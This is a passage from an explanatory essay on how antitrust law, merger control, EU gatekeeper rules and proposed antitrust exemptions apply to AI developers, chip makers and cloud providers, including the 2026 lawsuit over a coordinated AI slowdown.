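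Alcoa still lost, because it had kept building capacity before demand arrived, which left newcomers nothing to supply. By that reasoning, a developer that leased data centres years ahead might be liable. Later courts were more lenient. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court excused monopolies that result from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell, which ran burglar and fire alarm services, lost anyway because it had bought competitors and used restrictive agreements. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court added that a monopolist may lawfully charge monopoly prices. The ruling also made it hard to sue a monopolist for refusing to deal with its rivals, so a developer could often legally favour its own applications.

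A developer that won 80 per cent of all AI sales by training better models, and charged three times its marginal cost, would be acting lawfully. If it also paid large customers to refuse rival models for five years, a court could find it liable. But the court might only order it to drop those contracts, and the developer would keep the lead it had earned with better models.

No frontier developer has a share like that. Anthropic has about a third of the generative AI market, and Hand thought 33 per cent was certainly too little for a monopoly and doubted whether even 60 per cent was enough. Three developers that keep prices high without agreeing to do so do not break American antitrust law. Nvidia's share of the chip market is large enough for a monopoly, but a court would also need proof that it had excluded rivals.

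European law goes a little further and prohibits dominant companies from charging unfairly high prices. Regulators seldom bring such cases because they have to work out what a fair price would be. This is especially hard for AI, where a developer charging three times its marginal cost may barely be covering the cost of training its models.

### Merger control

Authorities can block a merger without showing that anyone behaved badly. American law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and under guidelines published in 2023, the authorities presume harm if a merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. In the earlier four-firm example, the merger of the two smallest firms added 400 points and took the index to 3,400, so the two firms would have to show that it was harmless, even if it made them a stronger rival to the leader.

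Merger control can keep start-ups independent and stop companies from buying their suppliers or customers. It doesn't apply when a developer grows by building its own products, and a buyer can try to avoid it by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

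An important deal can also escape merger review because the target's revenue is small. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year, and the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have European sales above €250 million. Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which suggests that revenue is a poor measure of the deal's importance. Germany and Austria avoid this problem by also considering the price paid.

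The Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed and approved Nvidia's 2024 purchase of another small company, Run:ai, after Italy asked it to. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review the deal, and Bologa reports that a ruling is due in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to examine large AI companies' purchases of small ones.

The Hugging Face deal could affect how freely open models spread. According to Bologa, the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would tie the site's users to Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other chip makers, but this would be hard to police because Nvidia could favour itself in small ways, such as by making sure each new model ran well on its own chips first.

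### Duties that come with size

The EU's Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, imposes duties on large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, before anyone has proved abuse. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it has either European sales of at least €7.5 billion a year or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' in search results, or use business customers' private data to compete with them. These duties directly target the step where a developer enters its customers' markets.

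However, the Act applies only to listed kinds of service, which include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models. The first gatekeepers the Commission named, in 2023, included Google's parent, Amazon and Microsoft, but not for their cloud services. Counting users is a poor measure of a cloud provider's reach, because one business customer may serve millions of people.

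In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to make Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services subject to the Act anyway, and aimed to finish within a year. A new gatekeeper has six months to comply, so a decision in November 2026 would not bind either company until May 2027. The Commission has applied the Act to AI more directly through products it already covers. In January 2026 it began specifying how Google must give rival AI assistants access to the Android features that its own assistant uses, and how it must share search data with chatbot providers.

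Interoperability rules, which require products from different companies to work together, make it easier for users to leave a developer. Suppose a rival's personal agent is worth $5 a month more to a user, but moving her records and permissions would take $100 worth of effort. She would need 20 months to break even. If her current developer had to transfer them automatically and the effort fell to $10, she would need two months. The EU's Data Act takes this approach with cloud services of every size, and is due to ban charges for switching provider from January 2027.

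A company can obey such a rule in a way that makes it useless, for example by adding confusing menus or new fees. In April 2025, more than a year after the rules took effect, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app makers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Opening an agent's access to email and bank accounts also creates new ways for attackers to get in, so developers have a legitimate reason to resist, which they can also use as a pretext.

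### Separating infrastructure from applications

A government could instead forbid a company that owns essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that use it. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a customer's. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued for similar rules in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). Under such rules, a cloud company might have to sell its AI model business, or an AI developer might have to choose between selling access to its models and selling applications. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division quoted by Bologa, worries that a dominant cloud provider could give its own AI products better prices or better access to computing.

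Separation removes the motive to favour one's own products, so regulators don't need to detect every slow answer or hidden limit. But it can bring back the double profit margin, which in the earlier example meant a price of 80 instead of 60. Separation therefore raises prices least where one of the two layers is already competitive and adds little margin.

Courts and regulators would also have to decide where a model ends and an application begins. A chatbot that writes and runs programs is arguably both, and a developer could avoid a ban on programming tools by building the same features into its model.

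### Public computing and shared windfalls

Alcoa eventually lost its monopoly because the government owned factories that it could transfer to competitors. During the Second World War, the United States paid for new aluminium plants, many of which Alcoa built and ran. The government later transferred plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, and by 1950 Alcoa had only about half of the country's aluminium capacity. A judge then decided there was no need to break Alcoa up.

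Public computing capacity could do something similar for AI by lowering the cost of entry. In the earlier example, cutting each developer's training cost from $20 billion a year to $5 billion made room for six developers instead of three. But a government would have to cover the other $15 billion a year for each developer, or $90 billion a year for all six. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion plan for large AI computing centres, while four American companies expected to invest about 30 times as much in 2026 alone.

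Even a generous computing subsidy might not increase the number of developers. If computing became cheaper for all of them, they could respond by training larger models, as Sutton's theory predicts, and the market would support no more firms than before. Much of the money would also go to Nvidia. Public computing seems more promising for universities, safety researchers and companies that adapt open-weight models, because they don't need to match a frontier training budget.

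Sharing windfall profits takes effect only after a developer has become rich. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. One threshold they discuss is 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Nvidia was earning only about a fifth of that in late 2026, so nobody would owe anything yet. This makes the promise easy to sign now, but a company might try to escape it later, much as OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns.

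A tax would be harder to escape, but it would not reduce market power. Suppose a developer can make $10 billion by charging a high price or $8 billion by charging a lower one. If the government takes half the profit, the developer still prefers the high price, because $5 billion is more than $4 billion. The public gets money but no say over what the developer does. A steep tax can also discourage risky investment. A $5 billion project with a one-in-ten chance of earning $100 billion is worth trying, since it brings in $10 billion on average. If the government takes 60 per cent of the earnings and bears none of the losses, that average falls to $4 billion, which is less than the project costs.

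### Inquiries and how long they take

American agencies are looking mainly at chips. Bologa reports that the FTC is investigating whether Arm, whose processor designs many chip makers use, is exploiting that position as it starts to sell data-centre chips itself. The FTC may also pursue the partnerships between cloud companies and developers. *Eyes on AI*, by the law firm White & Case, treats the FTC's earlier AI report as an early guide to the current agency's approach, even though President Trump rescinded two of his predecessor's orders on AI.

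In Europe, competition authorities have focused on how AI products reach their users. The Commission is examining Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face, and in December 2025 it opened a case on whether Meta had unlawfully kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. In Britain, the competition authority gave Google's search business "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows the authority to impose special rules on it. The decision covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. In July 2025, an inquiry group had recommended that the authority consider the same status for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

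Past cases against technology companies give an idea of the likely delay.

| Case or inquiry | Began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU case on Google's shopping service | November 2010 | Google lost its final appeal in September 2024 | almost 14 years |
| US case on Google's search monopoly | October 2020 | Judge ordered remedies in September 2025 | almost 5 years |
| US case on Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | FTC lost in November 2025 | almost 5 years |
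| UK inquiry into cloud services | October 2023 | Final report in July 2025 | 22 months |
| UK review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | December 2023 | Authority found no merger to investigate, March 2025 | 15 months |

The Justice Department sued Google over search before Anthropic existed. The judge's order did cover AI, barring Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. In a speech that month, Slater said her division was winning important battles to keep AI markets competitive. But an order that takes five years can do little for competitors that fail while the case is pending. Former regulators Bill Baer and Tom Wheeler conclude in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets.

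### The case for waiting

The FTC's defeat by Meta shows the opposite danger, that a market can change before a case is decided. By the time the judge ruled, many people were spending their time on TikTok, and he found that Meta did not have a monopoly. AI is changing faster than social media did, and Anthropic has already overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, argued in March 2026 that competition authorities should be wary of intervening because America had at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking one another.

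Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar who became a judge, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that high profits will attract competitors who wear down a monopoly a court has wrongly left alone, but that nothing corrects the mistake when a court wrongly forbids an efficient practice.

Suppose blocking a harmless merger costs customers $2 billion a year in lost efficiency, or $40 billion over 20 years. Suppose also that allowing a harmful merger costs them $5 billion a year until competitors arrive. If competitors take three years, the harmful merger costs only $15 billion, so the court should lean towards allowing mergers. If they never arrive, it costs $100 billion over 20 years. Easterbrook's argument is therefore quite good for applications and ordinary models, where newcomers can copy products or enter the market cheaply, and much weaker for advanced chips and the largest data centres.

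Regulation can also entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson and two colleagues, found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the EU's 2018 privacy law took effect. Websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers, so the suppliers' market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The Digital Markets Act avoids most of this problem by applying only to very large companies.

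### The request for an antitrust exemption

In 2026 antitrust law also became an obstacle to a pause in AI development, which developers said they wanted for safety. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in an essay that summer, and soon afterwards Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement.

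Developers can carry out some of their proposals alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised on its own to give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow. Limits on how fast models improve are much harder to adopt alone. In his September essay, Amodei called some of this coordination between developers "legally challenging" and said it would need government support.

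*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the lawsuit and the statements that preceded it. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI. They say the companies publicly agreed to slow down, and that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

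The consumers argue that a slowdown could harm people who pay for AI, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They are asking for three times their losses. If a court valued the missing improvements at $2 a month for each of 50 million subscribers over six months, the loss would be $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. A developer might avoid useful safety talks to escape even a small chance of such a judgment.

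According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Congress had been more receptive. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

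The suspicion has a sound economic basis. In the earlier model, three developers that share a $200 billion market each have about $22 billion a year left before training costs. If each spends $20 billion on training, it keeps about $2 billion. If all three agree to halve that spending, none falls behind, their sales stay the same, and each keeps about $12 billion. A slowdown could therefore make them much more profitable, whether or not it made anyone safer.

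But at that lower training cost the market has room for a fourth developer, so the extra profit would last only if something kept newcomers out. An agreement that restrained only the most capable models would weaken the leaders' position by giving open-weight developers time to catch up, whereas requiring licences or costly tests for everyone would protect it. So whether the proposal concentrates power depends mostly on which developers it binds, and much less on whether Amodei and Altman are sincere.

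Supporters of a slowdown think the danger justifies this risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared rapidly self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". In July, 1,134 people in the industry asked Washington for a way to slow down, and critics raised other doubts. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said the companies "could just stop".

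Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law. They welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that rejected safety as a reason for suppressing competition. Professional engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors.

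Guidance could especially help small developers. Just Security reports that company lawyers can't easily approve even a direct conversation between researchers about a security flaw that affects both their models, and that start-ups have fewer resources for such legal review. An article in Lawfare suggests legal protection for safety work, modelled on an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. The Defense Production Act already lets the government supervise voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Even Hanley and Rao, who call the exemption request a ruse, propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

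Companies need much less legal protection to share a warning about a dangerous flaw than to agree on how fast to improve their products. If that pace needs a limit, Congress could impose one without any agreement among the companies. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing, outside evaluators and limits on AI systems improving themselves. A statute would not bind Chinese developers, and the leading companies would try to shape it. But legislators could exempt smaller developers and change the limit later, whereas under a private agreement the companies would make both decisions themselves.
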